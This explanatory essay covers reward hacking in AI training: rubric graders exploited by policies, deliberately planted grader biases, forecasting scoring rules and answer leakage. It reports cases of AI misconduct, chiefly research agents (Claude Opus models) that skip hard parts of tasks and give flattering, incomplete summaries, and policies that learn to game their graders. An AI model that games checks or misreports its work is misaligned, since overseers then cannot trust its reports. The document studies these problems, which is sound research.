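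The new experiment had no human raters, which leaves part of the question open. About 28% of the answers were still wrong after training, and the experiment did not measure how convincing those answers were. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the programming task. Its limits were milder, cutting short about 30% of problem descriptions, though a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. The researchers would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result. That result is also simpler, since the reward only required passing two easy tests and the human raters relied on similar ones.

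### When people judge well

The correct answers for the reading task also came from people. Three to five readers with no time limit decided which option was right for each question. Their choice counts as correct by definition, so we can't calculate their error rate in the same way. But the contrast suggests that the raters who got over 40% of their verdicts wrong mostly lacked time rather than ability.

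Expert knowledge helps catch errors that more reading would not reveal. The review of medical communication describes a study in which physicians marked a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful and gave them lower scores for usefulness or correctness. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checkers could assess claims that participants could not check during the conversation. Experts still need time, as Feldman and Karbasi did to find the flaws in GPT-5's proofs.

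People may also judge advice better when they have no stake in it. The forum's users had judged the people in Cheng and colleagues' four quarrels to be in the wrong. Participants who imagined being those people felt much more in the right when a reply took their side. An outsider rating the advice has less reason to enjoy the flattery. The experiments didn't test this directly, though, and outsiders also hear only one side of the story.

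Quick results make a larger difference when people use the same source repeatedly. Suppose a good route planner finds the fastest way 90% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time, and the driver can tell each time whether the route was the fastest. After one trip, the good planner has a 90% chance of earning the driver's approval and the poor one 60%. If the driver instead makes ten trips and approves only of planners that were right at least nine times, the good one has a 74% chance and the poor one 5%. The gap grows from 30 to 69 percentage points, although the driver knows no more about traffic.

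People can't judge career advice through such a series of trials, because few change careers ten times. Even a quick test reveals only the errors it reaches. The student programmers could run the code and see the output within seconds, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs because their tests didn't reach the faults.

People who notice errors may not lower their ratings enough either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified a series of samples with help from an AI that made mistakes. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned and 81.6% of those who had not said they had noticed errors. Yet participants who accepted more of the AI's bad suggestions, and so made more mistakes themselves, also tended to find its suggestions more helpful, with a correlation of 0.43. A developer who collected only these opinions would not see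 that the more favorable ones tended to come from people the AI had misled more.

Developers can also track whether users come back, which seems closer to the driver's ten trips than a rating after one answer is. This works for a route planner, because people abandon one that keeps sending them into traffic. For personal advice, it can reward agreeing with users instead of advising them well. After a single conversation about their own quarrel, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were 13% more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot than to the disapproving one.

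## Essays and research reports

A page of advice may contain a dozen claims, while a research report can contain hundreds. A reader has to check each claim separately to find out whether the report is right, and few readers have time to check more than a handful. A long report can also mislead without containing any false claims. A wrong report can therefore be easy to pass off as right, even though a completely right one is hard to write.

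### Sixty claims and ten checks

Suppose a town council asks an AI model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and gets a report with 60 factual claims. Three of them are seriously wrong. The model has given the battery life of a different bus, dropped a zero from the price of a power connection and counted on a subsidy that has expired. A councillor picks ten claims at random and checks them thoroughly. The chance that all three errors are among the other 50 claims is

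$$\frac{50}{60}\cdot\frac{49}{59}\cdot\frac{48}{58} \approx 0.57$$

so the councillor has about a 43% chance of meeting any error at all. More checks help, but slowly:

| Claims checked | Chance of meeting at least one error | Chance of meeting all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 71% | 3% |
| 32 | 90% | 14% |
| 58 | 100% | 90% |

Finding one error is enough to send the report back, but the council can't rely on the report until someone has found all three. The table's figures also apply only if the councillor recognises every error they look at. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in ten checks falls to 23%.

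Three errors in 60 claims is an accuracy of 95%. If a model gets each claim right at that rate, independently of the others, about one report in 22 has no errors. A reader who checks ten random claims finds nothing wrong in 60% of reports, and 92% of the reports that pass this check contain at least one error. It takes 1.8 attempts on average to produce a faulty report that passes and 22 to produce a faultless one, a ratio of about 0.08.

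Training on such spot checks could still work. A report with three errors passes 57% of the time and one with six errors passes 32% of the time, so training would favour the report with fewer errors. The policy can't learn to hide its errors from the checks, because the claims are picked at random. Real readers, however, look at the summary, follow the links or check the figures they happen to know, so a policy trained on their verdicts could learn to get those claims right and be careless with the rest.

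Checking claims also doesn't reveal what a report leaves out. Suppose all 60 claims are right, but the model never mentions that electric buses lose range in cold weather, and the town has long winters. The recommendation may then be wrong, and the councillor has to know enough about electric buses to notice the omission. The same is true of misplaced emphasis, for example if the model spends three pages on fuel savings and half a sentence on the power connection.

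A commenter on Redwood Research's post about misaligned AIs describes a real case of misplaced emphasis. The commenter runs a company that uses AI to scan software for security flaws. When the AI finds nothing serious, it tends to report things that a check would confirm as true but that don't matter. One typical warning is that a web page loads a program from Google Analytics, and that anyone who took over Google Analytics could reach the customers.

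### Grading with a rubric

A rubric tells a grader what to look for, so the grader doesn't have to sample claims. Each question has its own rubric, in which criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. The grader, usually another language model, sets $g_k$ to 1 if it thinks the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that it credits:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

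A rubric for the bus report might give 5 points for comparing total costs, 3 for discussing range in winter and 2 for naming the subsidy's deadline. A report that covers costs and the deadline but not winter range gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. If the grader wrongly credits it for winter range as well, it scores 1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a policy trains on such scores. It is the study of medical questions that Gupta and Joshi describe in their survey. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not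 used in training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the grader had newly given the policy credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three judges on the panel rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise as the original model when trained with the weak grader on medical questions.

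The rise could have happened without the policy getting better at fooling the grader, because once a policy runs out of real improvements, mistakes make up more of the new credits, including credits that come and go by chance. But an outside test suggests that training with the weak grader did some harm. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 in the first 200 steps and then fell to 0.28. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.32 and stayed there.

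Some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did.

Language models sorted the 53,447 wrong credits from all four main runs into three kinds. One rubric criterion can illustrate them. It requires an answer to state that in pregnancy, plasma volume grows more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood.

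- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader settled for some of them, although its instructions told it to require them all. An answer might mention the growth in plasma but not the dilution.
- In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. An answer might call mild anaemia normal in pregnancy, and the grader would supply the reason itself.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. It might state only that pregnancy affects the blood.

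The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently produced more and more text that came close to meeting the criteria, which the weak grader accepted, rather than converging on one trick as policies did with the planted phrases in maths.

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising until about the end of training, so it couldn't be used to detect this. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood should rise as the policy learns what good answers contain. With the weak grader, it stopped rising within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

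### What the rubric leaves out

The strong grader's rubric scores roughly agreed with the panel's throughout training, so its policy really was meeting more of the criteria. When the panel's judges used the medical rubrics to compare answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same judges worked without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

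| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements. The facts an answer should contain are easy to list, but nobody can list every way it might be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

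The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims, but false claims did not make up a larger share of the total. As in the bus report, the number of errors rises with the number of claims even if accuracy stays the same. At 95% accuracy, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 60 contains three.

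Another result helps explain why the answers became so long. When the researchers gave the untrained model the medical rubric along with the question, the panel scored its answers at 0.75. Without the rubric they scored 0.25, and training with the weak grader never raised this above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it had to guess what that was. A model that can't see the rubric can score higher by mentioning everything that might be on it, and it loses almost no reward for the padding.

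The judges' preference is not conclusive evidence of quality. Their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. They also had to rate conciseness. Patients or doctors might have given more weight to completeness. Each setup also had only one training run.

A developer can use both comparisons to tell a fallible grader from an incomplete rubric. If a better grader gives much lower scores with the same rubric, the original grader is making mistakes. If the better grader gives similar scores but careful judges without the rubric prefer other answers, the rubric is missing something. The two problems need different remedies. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones, but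 applying the same rubric more accurately could not remove the rest.

Rubrics that penalise more faults may agree more often with overall judgement. In HealthBench's rubrics, 22.5% of the weight is for things to avoid. Judges with and without these rubrics chose the same winner in 58.5% of clear cases, compared with 27.8% for the original rubrics. But HealthBench also used different questions, and people, not software, wrote its rubrics, so the penalties may not explain the higher agreement.

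### Planted biases and dropped criteria

In ordinary rubric training, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each bias on two sets of tasks, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. They suspect that in the other two the feature was too rare for the model to find in time.

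The delay before exploitation ranged from 68 to 478 steps and was shorter when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, for example, exploitation began around step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and around step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads along with them before the bonus has had much effect. Egashira and colleagues found something similar for trigger words.

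How hard the feature was to produce also seemed to matter. When the researchers simply asked the model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95%. After exploitation began, the format spread more slowly than the rest. This is only one run, but it fits the idea that making a feature harder to fake slows exploitation even when it doesn't prevent it.

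The biases hurt the model's performance. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A bonus this large and reliable is probably easier to exploit than most natural biases.

If a policy exploits a criterion because doing so earns the same reward at every training step, changing the criteria between steps might help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They used the same shortened rubric for all answers to a question so that GRPO could still compare them. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word, graded test answers every 20 steps.

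With complete rubrics, the two graders' scores rose together at first and then diverged. On medical questions, the stronger grader's score for an eight-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger grader's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the graders could not cause this divergence, because their scores would still rise and fall together.

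Dropping criteria reduced that fall to 18.0 points at a 30% dropout rate and 16.4 at 50%. Averaged over the last 200 steps, the stronger grader's score was up to 7 points higher with dropout than without it on scientific questions, and up to 2 points higher on medical ones. Peak scores were about the same, so dropout mostly slowed the decline.

Dropout may not do more because, on average, it leaves each criterion's influence on the reward the same relative to the others. An opening summary that makes any answer look well organised is still rewarded whenever the criterion for organisation is in use. Dropout only makes that reward less steady. Near-duplicate criteria weaken its effect further. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria together.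 This raised the stronger grader's scores further, but neither version can add a criterion missing from the rubric.

### Agents that oversell their research

Some AI agents work on a research task for hours, running experiments and writing code, and then write up the result. Most readers can't repeat all that work, so they mostly judge the write-up. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research describes in detail where this goes wrong. It records one experienced researcher's use of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and his guesses about the causes, so it can't establish how common the problems are.

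When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this at the end. It was most likely to skip the difficult parts of a task, where a reader couldn't easily see whether it had finished. Its summaries typically contained long lists of what it had done, sometimes with check marks. Yet when he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it immediately admitted that it hadn't.

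In another case, AI agents built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When asked to show some of the data, the AI presented a neat sample and mentioned no problem. It spotted the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues, but the reader had to think to ask.

Greenblatt also had separate AI reviewers examine the work. They helped, especially if he told them to distrust the write-up and named the kind of cheating to look for. But some write-ups convinced even reviewers who were looking for the kind of cheating that had happened. The reviewers' scores could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs in which the AI cheated achieved less but looked better. He estimates that measures tailored to each problem solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

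Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade. If graders mark down visible failures but overlook missing parts, training rewards a model for skipping whatever might fail and not reporting the omission. This is plausible given how rubric graders behave, but he had no access to the training and could not test it.

He notes that he gave the models unusually hard tasks and let them work alone for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when people work closely with a model on ordinary programming. He often couldn't tell whether a model was cutting corners or just not good enough, and he had not seen Anthropic's models tell clear, deliberate lies.

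Replies to the post, also on the Redwood Research page, mostly dispute what the behaviour means. An employee of an AI company agreed that models misrepresent how much they have done, and wrote that the post made him think this was more common than he had believed. But he attributed it to simple habits from training rather than a strategy, and considered it less frightening than a model that deliberately works against its developers. Another commenter, Wei Dai, distinguished models that don't try hard from models that try and still make mistakes, although the two can look the same to someone reading a report. He suggested that innocent mistakes could be the more serious problem because they are harder to notice.

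Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both estimates are for tasks as demanding for future models as his tasks were for Opus. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where even experts often disagree. One commenter reported that Opus 4.7, released days after the post, was better at finishing whole tasks, and Anthropic has released several newer models since. Better task completion would fit his forecast, because he was more confident that it would improve than that overselling would decline.

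### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues fear that such reports could become dangerous when AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, because developers might rely on the agents' findings to decide whether the next model is safe to release. They argue that training on approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Human research also has to win approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on AI research is stronger. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers aren't used to spotting, and may produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

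We can test the core of this argument with the replicator equation. Suppose 60% of a policy's reports have no serious error, 30% have an obvious one and 10% have a subtle one. Reviewers accept 10% of the reports with an obvious error and 90% of those with a subtle one. The table shows the mix after five units of training time, first if reviewers accept every report with no serious error and then if they accept only 80% of them.

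| Kind of report | Before training | Sound reports always accepted | Sound reports accepted 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious error | 60% | 90% | 78% |
| Obvious error | 30% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Subtle error | 10% | 9% | 21% |

In both cases, nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, as Bowkis and colleagues predict. But if reviewers accept every sound report, the policy improves a great deal and subtle errors don't become more common. They become more common only if reports that contain them are accepted more often than sound ones. That could easily happen if reviewers mark honest authors down for admitting doubts and failed experiments.

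The experimental results are also mixed. When Wen and colleagues trained small models on approval, people accepted more of the wrong answers, but the tasks were short. Mahmoud and colleagues' result is the closest test on longer answers, but its graders were AI models. Wrong credits made up a growing share of new credits with the weak grader but not with the strong one. The kinds of mistake also stayed the same, though one might expect stranger errors if training steadily exploited more of a grader's blind spots.

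No experiment has yet tested the argument on full research reports with human reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge reliably and non-experts can't. Researchers could train a model on the approval of non-experts and then have experts count the errors the non-experts missed. They also suggest using finished research whose results the model hasn't seen.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that supervision becomes hard when a system's work is too complex for people to establish the truth, and that current models have not really reached that stage. But errors can do damage before then. Greenblatt could recognise most of the flaws once he looked, but he had sometimes already built further work on them.

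Bowkis and colleagues also describe an error that reviewing papers individually would not catch. Suppose ten studies each test whether a new model is safe. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes each study 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000. Someone who began with even odds and saw the model pass all ten would be almost certain that it is safe.

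Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how such models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, even an unsafe model passes every study. The chance that the model is unsafe despite ten good results is then about one in eleven. Each paper may have stated its own uncertainty correctly, so a reviewer could check them all and miss the error, which is in how the final report combines them. In most fields, later results would eventually expose the error, but a developer who relies on the report may release an unsafe model first.

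## Forecasts

A forecast usually comes with a date by which everyone will know what happened, whereas a reader of a research report may never learn which of its claims were wrong. A grader can therefore judge a forecast immediately or wait for the outcome, and that choice largely determines how easy the forecast is to fake.

Suppose someone asks a model in March whether the central bank will cut interest rates before July, and the evidence supports a probability of 70%. A reader who grades the answer in March can only judge the argument. The model can argue as fluently for 95% as for 70%, and writing either argument takes less work than finding the right probability. A grader who waits until July can ignore the argument and compare the probability with what the bank did. The right probability is just as hard to find, but a persuasive argument no longer improves the grade.

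### Before the event, confidence sells

People who judge a forecast before its outcome is known may prefer one that is exaggerated. In experiments by Radzevick and Moore (2011), reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers trying to sell their advice were overconfident, and this helped them sell it. Competition between advisers made them more overconfident.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a blog post that repeats a press account of Moore's work, describes an experiment in which participants guessed weights and could buy advice. They saw how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's estimate. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence still influenced them more than past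 errors did. Showing readers how earlier forecasts turned out may therefore not be enough if they still choose by how sure the forecaster sounds.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. The most common example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

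$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. If the true probability of a rate cut is 70%, three possible forecasts fare like this:

| Forecast | Penalty if the bank cuts | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

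If the true probability is $q$, the average penalty is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

No forecaster can avoid the first part. The second part is zero only for an honest forecast, which makes the rule strictly proper.

On a single question, however, the exaggerated forecast of 95% usually scores better, because the bank cuts rates 70% of the time. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the honest forecaster has the lower total penalty 85% of the time, and over fifty, 98%.

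To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test, a grader needs about this many questions:

$$n \approx \frac{31.4\,q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

A grader needs about 105 questions to distinguish a forecast of 95% from an honest 70%, and about 2,600 to distinguish 75% from 70%. The grader needs even more if many of the questions depend on the same election or war.

A small difference in forecasting scores can mean little. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting website Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points, a statistically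 significant margin.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A grader could test whether one forecaster knows anything, rather than compare scores. The classic test is calibration. A forecaster passes if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 60% of the days given a 60% chance, and so on.

Calibration alone is a poor measure of knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Someone who forecasts 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. The second forecaster is much more useful and has an average Brier penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the first.

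The first forecaster needs to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing this. Their method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and it picks each new forecast partly at random. In the long run, it is almost certain to be calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast could prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

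In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to every test that meets two conditions:

- It announces a pass or a fail after a finite number of outcomes.
- A forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 99%, whatever those probabilities are.

For any such test, some randomized forecasting method passes with the same 99% probability on every sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of what causes them. The theorem does not limit how much computation the method may use.

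One proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the opponent has to announce first the probabilities they will use to pick, the forecaster can report those probabilities and, by the second condition, pass 99% of the time. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference who has to announce their strategy first in such a game when both players may act at random. The forecaster must therefore also have a random strategy that works 99% of the time against every opponent.

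The theorem does not apply to a test that sets a pass mark on the Brier score, because such a test breaks the second condition. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, even a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.25 and would fail a test that requires 0.2 or lower. Other tests avoid the theorem by requiring more from the forecaster. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs one that ignorant forecasters cannot reliably pass, but it judges a complete theory, including what the forecaster would have predicted after events that never happened.

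### A test that takes hard computation to fool

Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, kept Sandroni's conditions and asked how much computation the ignorant forecaster would need. One of their tests treats wet and dry days as ones and zeros, and reads the sequence as a number followed by a list of prime factors, such as 221, 17, 13. It works like this:

1. If the list is not the correct factorisation of the number, the forecaster passes.
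2. If it is correct, the test looks up the probability that the forecaster gave to those factors after seeing only the number.
3. The forecaster fails if that probability was below a small threshold, say 1%.

Someone who reports the true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time, because failing requires an event that really had a probability below 1%. A forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities must be able to pass on any sequence, including a huge number followed by its correct factors. To pass, they must give those factors a probability of at least 1% before seeing them. Anyone could then draw possible factors at random from the forecasts, check them by multiplying, and expect to find the correct ones within about 100 draws. Fortnow and Vohra point out that a forecaster who can always pass this test without knowing the probabilities can therefore factor any number, and many encryption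 systems rely on nobody being able to factor huge numbers quickly.

As with Micali's proofs, a way to cheat exists but takes too much computation to find. A second test by Fortnow and Vohra is even harder to fool, because doing so requires solving the hardest problems in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, including all of NP.

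The complexity results of 2026 do not undermine either test. The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis is still far too slow to count as fast, and the factoring test assumes only that no fast method for factoring exists. Mathematicians have long had factoring methods that run faster than exponential time, but these are still too slow to factor the numbers used in encryption. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, but it would probably not help with the PSPACE test.

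Fortnow and Vohra seem to overstate their result when they conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance for practical forecasting methods. Their proof needs outcomes that can encode factorisations, and real weather doesn't encode them. They show that some tests are hard to fool, but the calibration tests people actually use are not.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

The ignorant forecaster is much worse off if someone who knows the true probabilities takes the same test. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test that compares how much probability two forecasters gave to what happened. According to its survey of earlier results, if one forecaster knows the true process and the other knows nothing, either the test picks out the informed one or their forecasts are nearly the same. So the ignorant forecaster can avoid losing only by making almost the same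 forecasts as the informed one.

Another approach, cross-calibration, checks how often it rains for each combination of the forecasters' predictions. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% passes the ordinary calibration test. But it rains on 90% of the days when the other forecaster says 90%, so cross-calibration shows that the first forecaster's 30% is wrong on those days.

Both tests need an informed competitor. If none of the forecasters know anything, a comparison only finds the least bad one. A comparison also doesn't show whether a good forecast was copied. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price works as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they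 were shown, and that none clearly beat it. Most would therefore have scored better by copying the price. Copying shows no forecasting skill, but unlike most faking, it gives the user a good forecast.

### Training AI on events that have happened

A developer can train a model on forecasting questions whose outcomes are available to the developer but not to the model. Luck affects the rewards, because an exaggerated forecast often scores higher than a calibrated one on a single question. But the model can't influence the outcomes, such as whether a central bank cuts rates, so it can't learn to make the lucky ones happen, and exaggeration scores lower over many questions.

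GRPO can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose a policy makes two forecasts of the rate cut, 65% and 75%. The higher forecast's penalty is 0.06 lower if the bank cuts and 0.14 higher if it doesn't. With a true probability of 70%, these differences cancel out on average, so training on them would leave the policy near 70%. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however much they differ. The higher forecast is better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training pushes the policy towards certainty.

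Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*AlphaBet*, 2026) proved a general version of this result and tested it by training the same model with and without the division. With the division, the model became overconfident and its Brier score got worse, although it picked the most likely outcome about as often. They therefore left the division out of their main system, which learns to search a news archive and then forecast. They trained the model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, asking about most events on several dates before the outcome. The test used 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, so these Brier scores add up the penalties for every outcome and can reach 2.

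| Forecaster | Most likely outcome was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Before training, the model picked the right outcome much more often than chance but scored hardly better than a forecaster who knew nothing, presumably because it was overconfident. To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues gave the same articles to the model before and after training. The trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. Articles found by the trained model lowered the penalty by another 0.01 to 0.02, whichever model read them. So the model had mostly learned to turn evidence into better probabilities, and to a lesser extent to find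 better evidence. The crowd's forecasts were still better. On a typical question, the trained model gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it, up from about half before training.

The choice of reward also matters. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to name an answer and give the probability that it was right. When training rewarded only right answers, the model's stated probabilities scored worse than those of a model that always claimed zero confidence. When the reward was a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence.

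That habit saved effort and lost the model almost no reward. Under this version of the score, an honest guess with a chance $c$ of being right earns $c^2$ on average, and "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. For a guess with a 10% chance, the difference is 0.01. Chandak and colleagues added a point for every right answer, which raised the average reward for such a guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The added point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so stating it honestly still earns the highest average reward. The final model's Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size.

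Models trained with different proper scoring rules forecast somewhat differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training with the Brier score produced the best Brier score on 965 new questions, while training with the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome produced the best calibration.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score as the reward. Training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament for AI systems from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models of the time. The tournament scale gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual questions could have scored 22.3, about half the trained model's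 score, by always answering 18.8%, the share of such questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had reported in October 2025 that the best model still trailed, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison relies on extrapolating from them. The institute acknowledges this, and the close Metaculus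 contest is consistent with its results.

These successes are weaker evidence for training on outcomes than they might seem. The leading ForecastBench system combines several models with a careful search for evidence. Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, before its developers had trained any model on outcomes.

### Answers that leak from later text

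Scoring a forecast after the event makes faking hard only if the forecaster didn't know the outcome. When a model is trained on past events, the outcome is already in news articles, and possibly in the text the model learned from. Looking it up takes far less effort than forecasting and earns a perfect score.

A forecasting question can give away its own answer. Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions to avoid this, but more than 40% of the questions they selected still contained the answer word for word. They had another model rewrite these questions and discarded those that still leaked the answer. When they skipped this step, training made the forecasting model worse, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all their filters improved forecasting more than training on 30,000 from which they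 had only removed the leaks.

Search can also leak outcomes. Websites update old articles, and a search engine may rank a page higher because of what happened later, so filtering results by date is not enough. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly copies of news sites and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the outcome. Ye and colleagues also used a dated archive, and trained only on events after the model's release, so the model could not have memorised them.

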